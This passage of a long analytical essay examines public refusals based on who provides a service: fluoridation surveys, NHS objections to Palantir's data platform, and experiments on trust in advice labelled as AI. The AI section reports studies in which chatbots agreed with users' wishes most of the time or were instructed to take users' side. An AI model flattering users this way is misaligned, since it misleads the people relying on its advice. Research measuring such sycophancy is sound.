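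The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,639 American adults in April 2026. It asked them about fluoride, their confidence in two sources of information on it, and whether they supported Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the movement associated with Kennedy. About a quarter said they supported MAHA.

| | All adults (%) | MAHA supporters (%) | Non-supporters (%) |
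|---|---|---|---|
| Would favour fluoridating their community's water | 43 | 26 | 63 |
| Would oppose it | 23 | 41 | 11 |
| Confident in the American Dental Association on fluoride | 74 | 68 | 83 |
| Confident in Kennedy on fluoride | 34 | 74 | 9 |

Distrust of dentists cannot explain most of the lack of support for fluoridation among MAHA supporters. Of these supporters, 68 per cent trust the dental association on fluoride but only 26 per cent would favour fluoridation, so at least 42 per cent trust the association and still do not favour fluoridation. Many of them also trust Kennedy, who gives the opposite advice, so some may not know whom to believe. Sapolsky described similar confusion in the 1960s, but the experts opposing fluoridation now include the health secretary.

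Many people also know little about fluoridation. In the same survey, 46 per cent said they were not familiar with the use of fluoride in American water, and 41 per cent were unsure whether their own supply contained it. Opinions based on so little knowledge can easily change during a campaign.

### Provider, compulsion or risk

Officials who end fluoridation usually say that forcing it on people is wrong or that it might be unsafe. The council in Grayling, Michigan, voted 4–0 to stop in May 2025, and one member explained, "Don't force them to have it in their water." Supporters of the decision in Two Rivers said much the same. In Davie County, North Carolina, supply problems ended fluoridation in 2026, but officials also argued for individual choice (Blythe, 2026, *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*). In Yorktown, New York, the town supervisor stopped fluoridation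 in 2024 because of the federal ruling on fluoride and IQ (Fortune, 2024).

These explanations may be incomplete, since officials are unlikely to say in public that residents distrust them. But opponents' attitude to chlorine also suggests that the provider is not the main problem. Cities add chlorine to the same water, and Martin notes that opponents accept the distinction between chlorine, which treats the water, and fluoride, which treats the people who drink it. Someone who refused fluoride because she distrusted the water department should be at least as worried about its chlorine.

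Grayling's city manager pointed out that people who want fluoride can still get it from toothpaste or the dentist. A café owner there, who had been a dental assistant for seven years, encourages children to have fluoride treatment at the dentist but does not want it in the water. She may be objecting to the city as the provider, but the dentist also asks permission and puts the fluoride on the teeth instead of having people swallow it. To separate these reasons, the city would have to offer optional fluoride, for example as free tablets, and see who took it. Someone who refused the tap water but took the tablets would be objecting to compulsion, which, as the first section explained, is different from refusing a provider.

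The objection to compulsion is stronger for fluoride than for vaccines, because fluoride protects only the person who drinks it and tooth decay does not spread through a school as measles does. It is also stronger now than in 1950, because almost anyone can buy fluoride toothpaste. But some of the people who object to compulsion have themselves given residents little say. Grayling's council did not consult residents before its vote, and the city announced the change online ten weeks after the treatment stopped. State bans prevent towns from choosing fluoridation. According to IADR's *Fluoride Policy Tracker* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration also moved in October 2025 to restrict prescription fluoride supplements for children under three, which removes one alternative for families who want fluoride.

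Some distrust of water officials is nonetheless warranted, though there was never any evidence of a communist plot. Grayling's water operator said that people there had paid more attention to their water since lead contaminated the supply in Flint, another Michigan city, and since chemicals linked to a military base polluted local waterways. Neither case involved fluoride, but both are reasons to doubt an official who says the water is safe. People also have reason to doubt an official who claims that fluoride has no adverse effects at all, because it marks some people's teeth.

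Most of the opposition therefore seems to concern risk and compulsion, with distrust of the provider making people more willing to believe in the risk, though nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. The alienation explanation also needs rethinking now that federal leaders share the doubts, because a voter who rejects fluoride in 2026 may be following the health secretary's advice. Grayling's officials said their vote would have happened without Kennedy, but the acting mayor of Hillsdale, also in Michigan, linked his plans for the city's water to Kennedy's new job.

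Supporters of fluoride now distrust the federal government. In February 2026 paediatric dentists complained that the EPA's plan relied on discredited reports, and 140 organisations shared their concern (American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry's *Pediatric Dentists, Children’s Health Advocates Sound Alarm* (2026)). They have some reason to be suspicious, since the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, says he is working "in lockstep" with Kennedy's department, and Kennedy had announced his conclusion before the review began. If the EPA finds harm at 0.7 milligrams, many dentists will suspect that it wanted that answer, even if the science is sound. If it finds none, the result should be unusually convincing to people who trust Kennedy, because the agency would be contradicting him.

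## Palantir and the NHS data platform

Hospitals in England use the Federated Data Platform to manage operations, beds and waiting lists. Many of the platform's opponents object to its supplier, Palantir, an American data-analysis firm that also works for armed forces and for US immigration enforcement. Several leading critics in Parliament agree that the National Health Service (NHS) needs software of this kind, but they want it from another supplier. Opponents of fluoridation, by contrast, mostly object to the fluoride or to having no choice about it.

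### What the platform does

To schedule an operation, a hospital may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. Powell explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026) that the platform connects such systems and shows their contents together, without copying everything into one central database. Each NHS trust (which runs hospitals or other services) and each integrated care board (which plans services for an area) controls its own version. NHS England, the national body, has another version for national planning, which is meant to hold no names or NHS numbers.

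Trusts choose from a set of tools. One finds gaps in operating theatre schedules, another shows why patients who are well enough to leave are still in hospital, and another tracks cancer patients from referral to treatment. The platform also has AI functions that summarise information and help staff write discharge summaries, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's written answer to Parliament, *NHS* (2026). The main objections to the platform do not depend on these AI functions.

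In November 2023 NHS England awarded the platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. It committed to only the first three years, which end in early 2027, with options to extend the contract by two years, then by one, and then by one more. The official notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), gives a value of £182 million and an end date in February 2027, so it seems to cover only the first term. The contract ends at that point unless the government extends it, though people often call the 2027 date a "break clause".

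### How much it helps

NHS England publishes results for each tool. The table gives the figures up to the end of March 2026, from *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026).

| Tool | Trusts reporting benefits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre scheduling | 39 | 111,589 additional patients had procedures |
| Inpatient waiting-list checks | 37 | 87,842 requests to remove a patient from the list |
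| Outpatient waiting-list checks | 16 | 218,389 requests to remove a patient from the list |
| Referral-to-treatment checks | 27 | 993,477 people removed from the list |
| Discharge planning | 25 | Days of delay down by 13.6 to 15.3 per cent |
| Cancer tracking | 2 | 6.8 per cent average improvement against the 28-day diagnosis target |

These figures do not establish what the platform caused, as NHS England itself acknowledges. The theatre figure, for example, comes from a simple calculation for each trust, set out in NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information*:

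additional patients = operations since adoption − (weekly average before adoption × weeks since adoption).

For a trust that did 200 operations a week before adopting the tool and 210 a week for the next 100 weeks, the formula gives 21,000 − 20,000 = 1,000 additional patients, even if the increase came from hiring surgeons. Some of an increase may also reflect recovery from the pandemic, which was under way when many hospitals adopted the tools. Martin Wrigley, an MP who has studied the contract closely, cited a British Medical Journal article that made this point about the trust ministers most like to visit, Chelsea and Westminster.

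The waiting-list figures have a different weakness. Removing people who have died, moved away or already had treatment makes a list more accurate, but the people still on it may wait just as long. Hospitals also removed such patients before they had the platform, and NHS England has no record of how many.

The benefits seem to vary widely between trusts. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), two MPs described the same Financial Times analysis differently. One said that Chelsea and Westminster had received 84 per cent of the benefit. The other said that its outpatient waiting list had fallen by 84 per cent, while about a third of trusts had gone backwards. Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the committee that organisations with poor technology were gaining most. Almost any digital system is an improvement for a hospital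 that relies on spreadsheets.

Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, was asked whether she was sceptical and replied, "I don't think we know yet." Nobody had compared the results with what would have happened without the platform.

A team from Imperial College London has begun a three-year evaluation that should do better. Its draft plan, Imperial Consultants' *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), relies mainly on interrupted time series, a method that follows an outcome for a long period before and after a change. In its simplest form the model is

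outcome = a + b × week + c × (after adoption) + d × (weeks since adoption),

where b is the trend that already existed, c is any sudden jump at adoption, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. A hospital that was already improving would therefore not get credit for continuing to improve. Where possible, the team will also compare trusts that use a tool with similar trusts that do not, and it will deliberately include trusts where adoption has been slow. The plan still warns that the method cannot prove cause and effect, since a hospital may adopt the software and change its staffing in the same month.

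The platform probably helps hospitals that had little before, but the size of the benefit is not yet known. This makes the case for it weaker than the case for polio vaccine in Kano, where the main uncertainty was about rumours rather than whether the vaccine worked.

### Objections to Palantir's other work

The objection to Palantir's military and immigration work would not apply if a company with no such work ran the same software. Palantir has contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, TechRadar reports. It also has a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Britain's Ministry of Defence, according to Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*. Campaigners also object to the politics of its co-founder Peter Thiel.

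This refusal is meant to avoid complicity, like that of the children who turned down a mean character's stickers. A doctor can believe that the software works and that patients' records are safe, and still not want to help a company whose other work she thinks is wrong. The contracts she objects to are public and Palantir does not deny them, so whether her distrust is warranted is irrelevant.

In the terms of the threshold rule, p is 1 for such a doctor, and accepting makes sense if

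B > C,

where C is the cost of complicity and B is the benefit compared with whatever the hospital would otherwise use. Suppose that C is 3. If the platform replaces spreadsheets and B is 10, the hospital should accept it. If the hospital already has a good system and B is only 1, it should refuse. So the same moral objection can reasonably lead to different decisions in different hospitals, and it becomes easier to act on as alternatives improve.

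Any complicity in using the platform falls on the doctor, while most of the benefit goes to patients, who may not share her objection. If avoiding the platform delays someone's operation, that patient bears part of the burden of her refusal. But her refusal may also have some influence on the company's future. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists uptake as one of the things NHS England assesses before extending the contract, so staff who avoid the platform are also putting pressure on the government to replace Palantir.

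### Objections that another supplier would inherit

A new supplier would only partly remove concern about access to patient data. Under the contract, Palantir may process data only as the NHS directs. It cannot sell the data, even in anonymised form, or use them to train AI models, and the data must stay in the United Kingdom. No MP at the June hearing cited a case of Palantir misusing NHS data.

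They did have an example of NHS England giving out wrong information. Its official privacy risk assessment had said that NHS staff could access certain patient data, when authorised outside support staff could too. The National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, raised concerns, and Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, said she was "very sorry" (Digital Health News, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). Gill told MPs that the error was in the description and that nobody's access had changed. She said all access was logged and time-limited.

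This error is evidence about NHS England more than about Palantir. It still matters to people who distrust Palantir, because the contract protects patients only if NHS England enforces it, and the team that audits access is also part of NHS England. People in Kano had a similar reason to doubt Nigeria's health ministry after the Pfizer trial. Engineers from any other company would need access too, so changing the supplier would not remove the need for an outside check, though it might make people less afraid of what the engineers would do.

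The NHS would also still depend on one supplier. It owns its data, the tools it commissioned and the standard format in which the platform describes things such as patients and beds, but Palantir owns Foundry, the product on which the platform runs. Hennessy compared the arrangement to a bank vault, where customers who change banks can take the contents of their safe-deposit boxes but must leave behind the bank's tools they have been using. He agreed that hospitals that had little technology before are most at risk of being locked in. These hospitals also seem to benefit most.

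The government replies that the contract lets the NHS export its data at any time and sets out how it would move to a new supplier. It has also left Palantir before, for the system that managed the Homes for Ukraine scheme. So leaving is possible, but the contract can't make it quick or cheap. Any company selling a complete, proprietary system would create much the same problem.

Doubts about value for money have even less to do with who owns the company. If the platform does not shorten waits enough to justify its price, buying the same platform from another company at the same price would not help. Hennessy also said nobody had properly established what the platform costs each trust locally, which is a reason for caution whoever supplies it.

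Critics also question how the government chose Palantir. City AM's *NHS* reports that the company received a £25 million contract for transition work, without competition, shortly before it won the main contract. NHS England says that several assessors chose the winner against published criteria in an open competition. The critics' objection is about the buyer's conduct, and a fair new tender would answer it even if Palantir won again.

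### Trusts, doctors and MPs

By the end of May 2026, 170 of the 205 trusts that provide hospital, community and mental health care had signed up to the platform and 139 were using it, though many used only part of it, as the table shows. In an April debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2026), an MP claimed that fewer than half of trusts had begun using it, largely because patients and clinicians were worried about the company. That figure was too low, since 117 acute hospital trusts alone were using it by the end of March. Gill instead blamed slow adoption on poor IT, different local systems and workplace culture. Nobody has measured how much Palantir's reputation contributed.

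Some trusts may have signed up because NHS England told them to, so the number of signatures doesn't measure enthusiasm either. Its planning guidance in October 2025 said that trusts "should" sign up, though officials later explained that this was not an order and that organisations with better tools could keep them. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, told MPs that the number of trusts did show whether they wanted or needed the platform.

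Greater Manchester's care board is the clearest example of an organisation that declined the platform. It did so mainly because it already had a system that included records from family doctors and that, according to Hennessy, could match the platform for the board's purposes. Hospitals in the same area do use the platform. The board might have declined the same software from any other supplier, so its decision is poor evidence of organisations refusing software because of who supplies it.

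Doctors who avoid the platform fit the definition better. Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, said that some clinicians were choosing not to use it because Palantir runs it. Lowden reports in *Doctors not using Palantir platform despite signing up, says HSCC chair* (2026) that she linked this to the company's work for immigration enforcement. Gill called her claim "not factual" because 139 trusts were using the platform. Moran pointed out that a trust can adopt software that some of its doctors refuse to use, but her evidence of such refusals came from people who had contacted the committee or journalists, so it doesn't show how many doctors are refusing.

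An MP told the April debate that the British Medical Association (the main doctors' union) and Unison, which represents other health workers, have asked for a system "based on ethics and values" (Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026)). Their briefing also argued that some local systems were already better, so their objection was not only moral.

Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving Palantir in 2027. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Britain's growing reliance on the company an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to *MPs’ warning over Palantir’s NHS contract welcomed* (2026) by the Doctors' Association UK, which campaigns against the contract. In a July letter quoted by The JC, the Health and Social Care Committee added that the reforms would fail if patients stopped sharing their data. This argument would hold even if patients'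 distrust were unwarranted, because the NHS would still lose the data.

### Patients who opted out

Some patients had already begun to withhold their data. In a letter published in September 2026, James Frith, who had succeeded Gill, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was making people less willing to share their records. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out of data sharing* reports that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. That is roughly one in a thousand people in England, and some of them would probably have opted out anyway.

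Opting out does not keep a patient's records off the platform when a hospital uses it to treat her. The national opt-out covers research and planning. The Department of Health and Social Care says in *NHS* (2025) that the opt-out does not apply to the platform, because the platform uses confidential records only locally and for direct care. A patient who opts out because of Palantir therefore mainly withholds her data from researchers and health planners who may have nothing to do with the company. After the Pfizer story, the effects of distrust similarly spread beyond that company when Nigerian parents refused vaccines made by others.

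These patients may still have had a sensible reason to opt out. If the opt-out is the only formal way to object, using it shows ministers that patients object, and Frith's letter suggests that ministers noticed. But anyone who thought opting out would stop Palantir's software from handling their hospital records was mistaken, and the NHS could prevent that mistake by explaining the opt-out clearly.

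### The case for keeping Palantir

Gill's main defence was that "the NHS cannot operate a procurement system based on political preference or opinion". Public buyers have to treat bidders fairly, and a minister who could exclude a company because of its founder's politics could exclude another for worse reasons. She accepted that a proven breach of British or international law would count against a supplier. She also argued that patients care most about who controls their data, and that the NHS controls it.

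This is a good answer to a demand that ministers punish Palantir for its owners' opinions. It does not answer a doctor or patient who refuses to deal with the company, because individuals owe bidders no such fairness. It also leaves out a practical concern. If patients withhold data because of the supplier, the service works less well, and a buyer can reasonably take that into account. Officials had warned an earlier health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform, according to a Guardian report cited at the hearing.

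Thompson made the strongest practical argument for keeping the company. He said the platform "works incredibly well" and that leaving would mean pausing its development while a replacement caught up. He had helped run the service and had an interest in defending it, but the pause he described is a real drawback and would affect patients, including those who have no objection to Palantir.

### Replacing the supplier but keeping the service

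NHS officials treated the future of the platform and the choice of supplier as separate questions. Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review* describes an official defending the platform while the government was still deciding about the contract. The NHS can in principle buy similar software elsewhere, but most of the medical cases lacked an alternative provider. A parent in Kano who distrusted the polio campaign, for example, had few other places to get the drops.

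It is less certain that a replacement is ready. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told MPs that Britain had the talent to build an equivalent, but that a fully British one was "a stretch". Critics often point to Greater Manchester as an alternative. The Computer Weekly opinion article *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled* says that Greater Manchester's system is a data warehouse built with American products such as Microsoft's SQL Server and Snowflake. Hennessy had himself told MPs that a board's planning system does a different job from the software that runs a hospital's daily work. Manchester is good evidence that a care board can do without Palantir, but it is not good evidence that hospitals could switch next spring.

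On 16 November 2026, Frith announced that the contract would run until March 2029 while the government held a new tender. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The tender will favour open standards, which make it easier to replace one part of a system without replacing the rest. Frith wants more British technology, but foreign companies can bid, and he did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and said it would invest more in Britain.

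Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the end of the contract, while DAUK's *Palantir* (2026) called the extra two years "a missed opportunity". A coalition that includes DAUK wants the government to plan the exit now and trusts to stop using the platform or stop expanding their use of it. Halting expansion would limit future dependence with few immediate drawbacks, but ending use before a replacement exists could harm patients in the hospitals that gain most from the software.

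The timetable is tight. The tender should start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, so if it starts after September it will finish after the contract ends. Hospitals would then still have to move to the new system. Thompson told MPs that changing supplier can take one to three years, including the procurement. The original contract allows two one-year extensions, and the government may come under pressure to use one. The final report of the Imperial evaluation is due in 2029, too late to inform the start of the tender.

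The tender seems designed mainly to reduce dependence on one supplier. If Palantir wins with open standards, the NHS will be able to switch suppliers more easily later, but this won't address objections to Palantir's military and immigration work. Choosing another company would address those objections, but the NHS would still find it hard to switch if that company used a closed system.

Changing supplier would also give some evidence of how much of the refusal was about Palantir. Fewer patients might opt out, and doctors who had avoided the old platform might use the new one. The comparison would be imperfect because the software and contract would change too.

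## The same advice labelled as human or as AI

Doctors who avoid the NHS platform because of Palantir might well use similar software from another company. Other people object to AI from any company. Researchers can isolate this objection more easily than most kinds of provider-based refusal, because they can give everyone the same text and change only its stated author. The Oakland experiment, by contrast, had to use real doctors, who may have differed in more than race.

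### Medical advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, asked 2,280 people in two experiments to rate answers to four health questions, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a doctor edited and checked them. Some participants read that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI chatbot had, and the rest, correctly, that both had contributed.

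In the first experiment, people thought the answers less reliable and less empathetic under the AI label, though just as easy to understand. The second, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, found the same and also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. They were less willing under the AI label, with a Cohen's d of at least 0.31. This measure is

d = (mean with human label − mean with AI label) / standard deviation of the ratings.

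If d is 0.31 and one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label will be more willing about 59 per cent of the time. If the label made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Adding a doctor to the AI label made little difference to how people rated the answers. People could not check the answers themselves, so those who knew that chatbots make things up had a fair reason to rate the AI's answers lower. That reason is weaker when a doctor has revised the answers, unless people suspect that the doctor only skimmed them.

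Reis and colleagues suggest that people find medical AI dehumanising, or think it ignores what is particular about them. Both explanations fit the lower empathy ratings, but the experiments tested neither.

### Doctors who say they use AI

The same team then tested whether AI affects how people see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults looked at invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

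| | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Willingness to make an appointment fell the most, with a d of 0.28 for administrative AI and about 0.4 for the other two. The administrative result is the most surprising, because software that handles paperwork should not change the medical care. But such software is an odd thing to mention in an advertisement, and people may have wondered why the doctor brought it up. The experiment had no advertisement that mentioned another new technology, so it can't show how much of the fall was specific to AI.

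When a doctor uses AI for diagnosis, the service is different, and a patient may reasonably care how the doctor uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany who imagined themselves as patients at an eye clinic. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in an eye scan, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis.

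In the second experiment, this difference disappeared when the doctor examined the scan alone before looking at the AI's suggestion. Many participants wrote that they worried a mistaken AI would sway the doctor's judgement. These people were objecting to how the doctor used the AI, and the clinic could satisfy them without giving it up.

### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 Americans to read advice from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The advice concerned cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing. They had published their predictions and analysis plan in advance.

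For the first two topics, people gave the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The gap was smaller when they rated whether the patient should follow the advice, with scores of 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22 out of 4. They also rated the human nurse as more competent and better intentioned, although both AI sources scored above the midpoint on both measures.

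The content of the advice mattered at least as much as the label. Half the participants read advice that matched common sense, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Ratings of whether to follow the advice were 0.28 points lower for the surprising version and about 0.15 points lower with the AI labels. A health service that wants people to follow unexpected advice may gain more by explaining it than by attributing it to a nurse.

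Landrum and colleagues give most attention to people who are sceptical of medicine, who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less well-meaning. AI could perhaps reach people who avoid clinics, but the correlation for the AI nurse was only 0.18, the analysis was exploratory, and there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. The scepticism questions also mostly measure self-reliance, so we can learn little from them about people who avoid doctors because of an abuse such as the Tuskegee study.

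### The writing and the label

AI advice differs from human advice in its wording as well as its label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) separated the two by varying both who wrote a text and who the reader thought had written it. The texts were advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by people and half by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

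In the second of two experiments, with 500 people, AI-written advice scored 4.05 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.46 for human-written advice. Regardless of who had written it, advice labelled as human scored 3.91 and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The advantage of AI writing (0.59 points) was nearly twice the penalty for the AI label (0.31 points).

The first experiment, with 641 people, found no statistically significant effect of the label, but ratings differed in the same direction. Almost a third of the original participants could not correctly recall what they had read about the author, so the researchers excluded them. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page. The two results are therefore compatible, and suggest that the label has little effect when people barely notice it. Even in the first experiment, honestly labelled AI advice scored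 3.91 for quality, compared with 3.64 for honestly labelled human advice.

The AI label also lowered scores for emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08 in the second experiment. These scores measured whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. A reader who thinks the author is a language model has good reason to give a lower score, so the drop need not reflect bias.

AI writing did less well in a study of financial advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) presented each piece of advice in three styles, with the same facts, figures and recommendation: a neutral, analytical AI style, a structured financial planner's style and the chatty style of an online forum. The 285 American participants saw correct labels, false labels or none. Even without labels, they preferred the planner's style to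 the AI style on 8 of 10 measures, so some apparent prejudice against AI may be a dislike of its writing style.

Correct labels changed little. When the AI-style text was falsely labelled as not from AI, people rated it as a better fit for the person's situation and higher in overall quality (d = 0.42 for both), but they were not detectably more willing to rely on it. Whether a service may hide its use of AI to gain acceptance is a question of legitimacy.

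The two studies disagree about AI writing mainly because they define it differently. Festor and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to sound human and picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human, whereas Kapadia and colleagues deliberately wrote in a detached style. A company can change its chatbot's style fairly easily, but the penalty for the AI label may last longer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment in which people judged the reasoning in written comments, found that trust was 0.76 points higher under a human label than under an AI one. The labels also influenced participants who knew AI well, so familiarity alone may not remove the penalty.

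### When people prefer the AI adviser

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants trusted AI far more than they trusted a human adviser. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully whom they would be talking to.

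People rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92) and more convincing by about the same margin. These differences are roughly three times the size of the label penalties in medical advice. Yet donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The conversations differed too much for this to be a test of the label. The AI wrote an average of 525 words and the human advisers 65. The AI also gave more facts and reasons, and it endorsed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Agreement seems to have made both kinds of adviser more likeable, since people saw advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative.

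The human adviser was also a stranger with no expertise, whereas the medical experiments compared AI with a licensed doctor or nurse. Someone can trust a doctor more than a chatbot, and a chatbot more than a random member of the public, without contradiction. For many everyday questions, the realistic alternative to AI is closer to the stranger than to the doctor.

Donations did not change, but trust in an adviser may still affect behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount, the average suggestion was £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from the humans. Two advisers who recommend the same thing will tend to produce the same decisions, even if people trust one of them much more.

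### Changing people's minds when they know it is AI

A better test of influence is whether an AI can talk people out of a false belief when they know it is an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the labels. However, "expert" did not necessarily suggest a human, and 21 per cent of participants given that label suspected they were talking to an AI.

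In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that when the subject was COVID-19, confidence in conspiracy beliefs fell by 7 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI. It fell by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening. Participants found it less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

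The 13-point figure may be too high. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, probably about a third of that group. People the conversation had failed to persuade may have been more likely to have such doubts. Those excluded started with similar beliefs to the rest, but this does not show that the conversation changed their minds as much. Ballot and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that people are warier of AI on health than on other subjects, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study.

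In both studies, people who knew they were talking to an AI still changed their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also warned some participants that the AI would try to change their beliefs. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning may have had a modest effect. Confidence fell much less, by 3.8 points, when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument.

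Costello and colleagues also combined three experiments with 2,594 people to see whether trust in AI mattered. It did, but even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average lowered their confidence by 10.7 points more than a comparison group that had discussed something unrelated.

Distrust does less damage here than in the vaccine cases, probably because people can assess an argument for themselves. A parent in Kano could not check a polio drop at the door, so she had to rely on whoever vouched for it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can still follow its reasoning and look up its facts. But these experiments, like the one in Oakland, include only people who agreed to take part, so they leave out those who distrust AI too much to start the conversation.

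Lower trust does not necessarily protect people from bad advice either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. With the banner, they were still about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

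A simpler banner, which said only that the chatbot was AI, had no detectable effect even on trust. Participants probably already knew that it was AI, as most people who open ChatGPT do.

### Why ratings and choices differ

Besides asking for ratings, Reis and colleagues ended the 2024 medical experiment by letting participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. With the human label, 19.3 per cent saved the link, compared with 18.5 per cent with the AI label. The margin of error on this difference is about 5 percentage points either way.

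If the label had shifted this decision as much as it shifted stated willingness to follow the advice, only about 12 per cent of the AI group would have saved the link. The experiment was large enough to show that a drop that big is unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice, and some people may have saved it out of curiosity.

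Ratings also leave out what it takes to get the alternative. In an experiment, reading a doctor's answer takes no more effort than reading a chatbot's. Outside it, a person will choose AI if

V(AI) − c(AI) > V(human) − c(human),

where V is how much she values the advice and c is what it costs her in money, time and embarrassment. Suppose she values a doctor's answer at 10 and the same answer from a chatbot at 8. If seeing the doctor costs her 5 and the chatbot costs nothing, the chatbot is worth 8 to her and the doctor 5. She would give the AI a lower rating and use it anyway.

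This is probably a large part of why a label penalty can coexist with mass use. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Landrum and colleagues quote its statement that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. These figures show that people find the service useful, but not how many follow its answers. They also leave out people who don't use it. In the nurse experiment, conducted in July 2025, 29 per cent of participants had never used generative AI.

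People may also revise their opinions by similar amounts after advice from sources they would rate differently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people answered questions that needed no expertise and then saw advice labelled as human or AI. They revised their answers about as much whichever label they saw. The penalty for an AI label should matter most when the human and AI options are equally convenient, such as when a patient chooses between two local doctors and only one advertises AI.

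### Distrust of AI or of its maker

Most label experiments compare a human with an unnamed AI, so they cannot separate distrust of machines from distrust of the companies behind them. A better design would give everyone the same answer and vary both whether it was labelled as human or AI and which organisation or country it was said to come from. The nurse experiment allows one comparison of this kind, between ChatGPT, which was presented with OpenAI's name, and the AI nurse, which was not. Their credibility scores did not differ significantly. The penalty there seems to have been for AI in general, although describing the AI nurse as a medical specialist may have offset a difference.

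National loyalties can matter more. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek on performance and on emotional trust, which included their willingness to share feelings and ideas with each model. They also said how far they trusted their government to manage AI. The table shows trust in each model, out of 5, for people whose trust in the government's management of AI was one standard deviation below or above average.

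| | Trust in government's handling of AI | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
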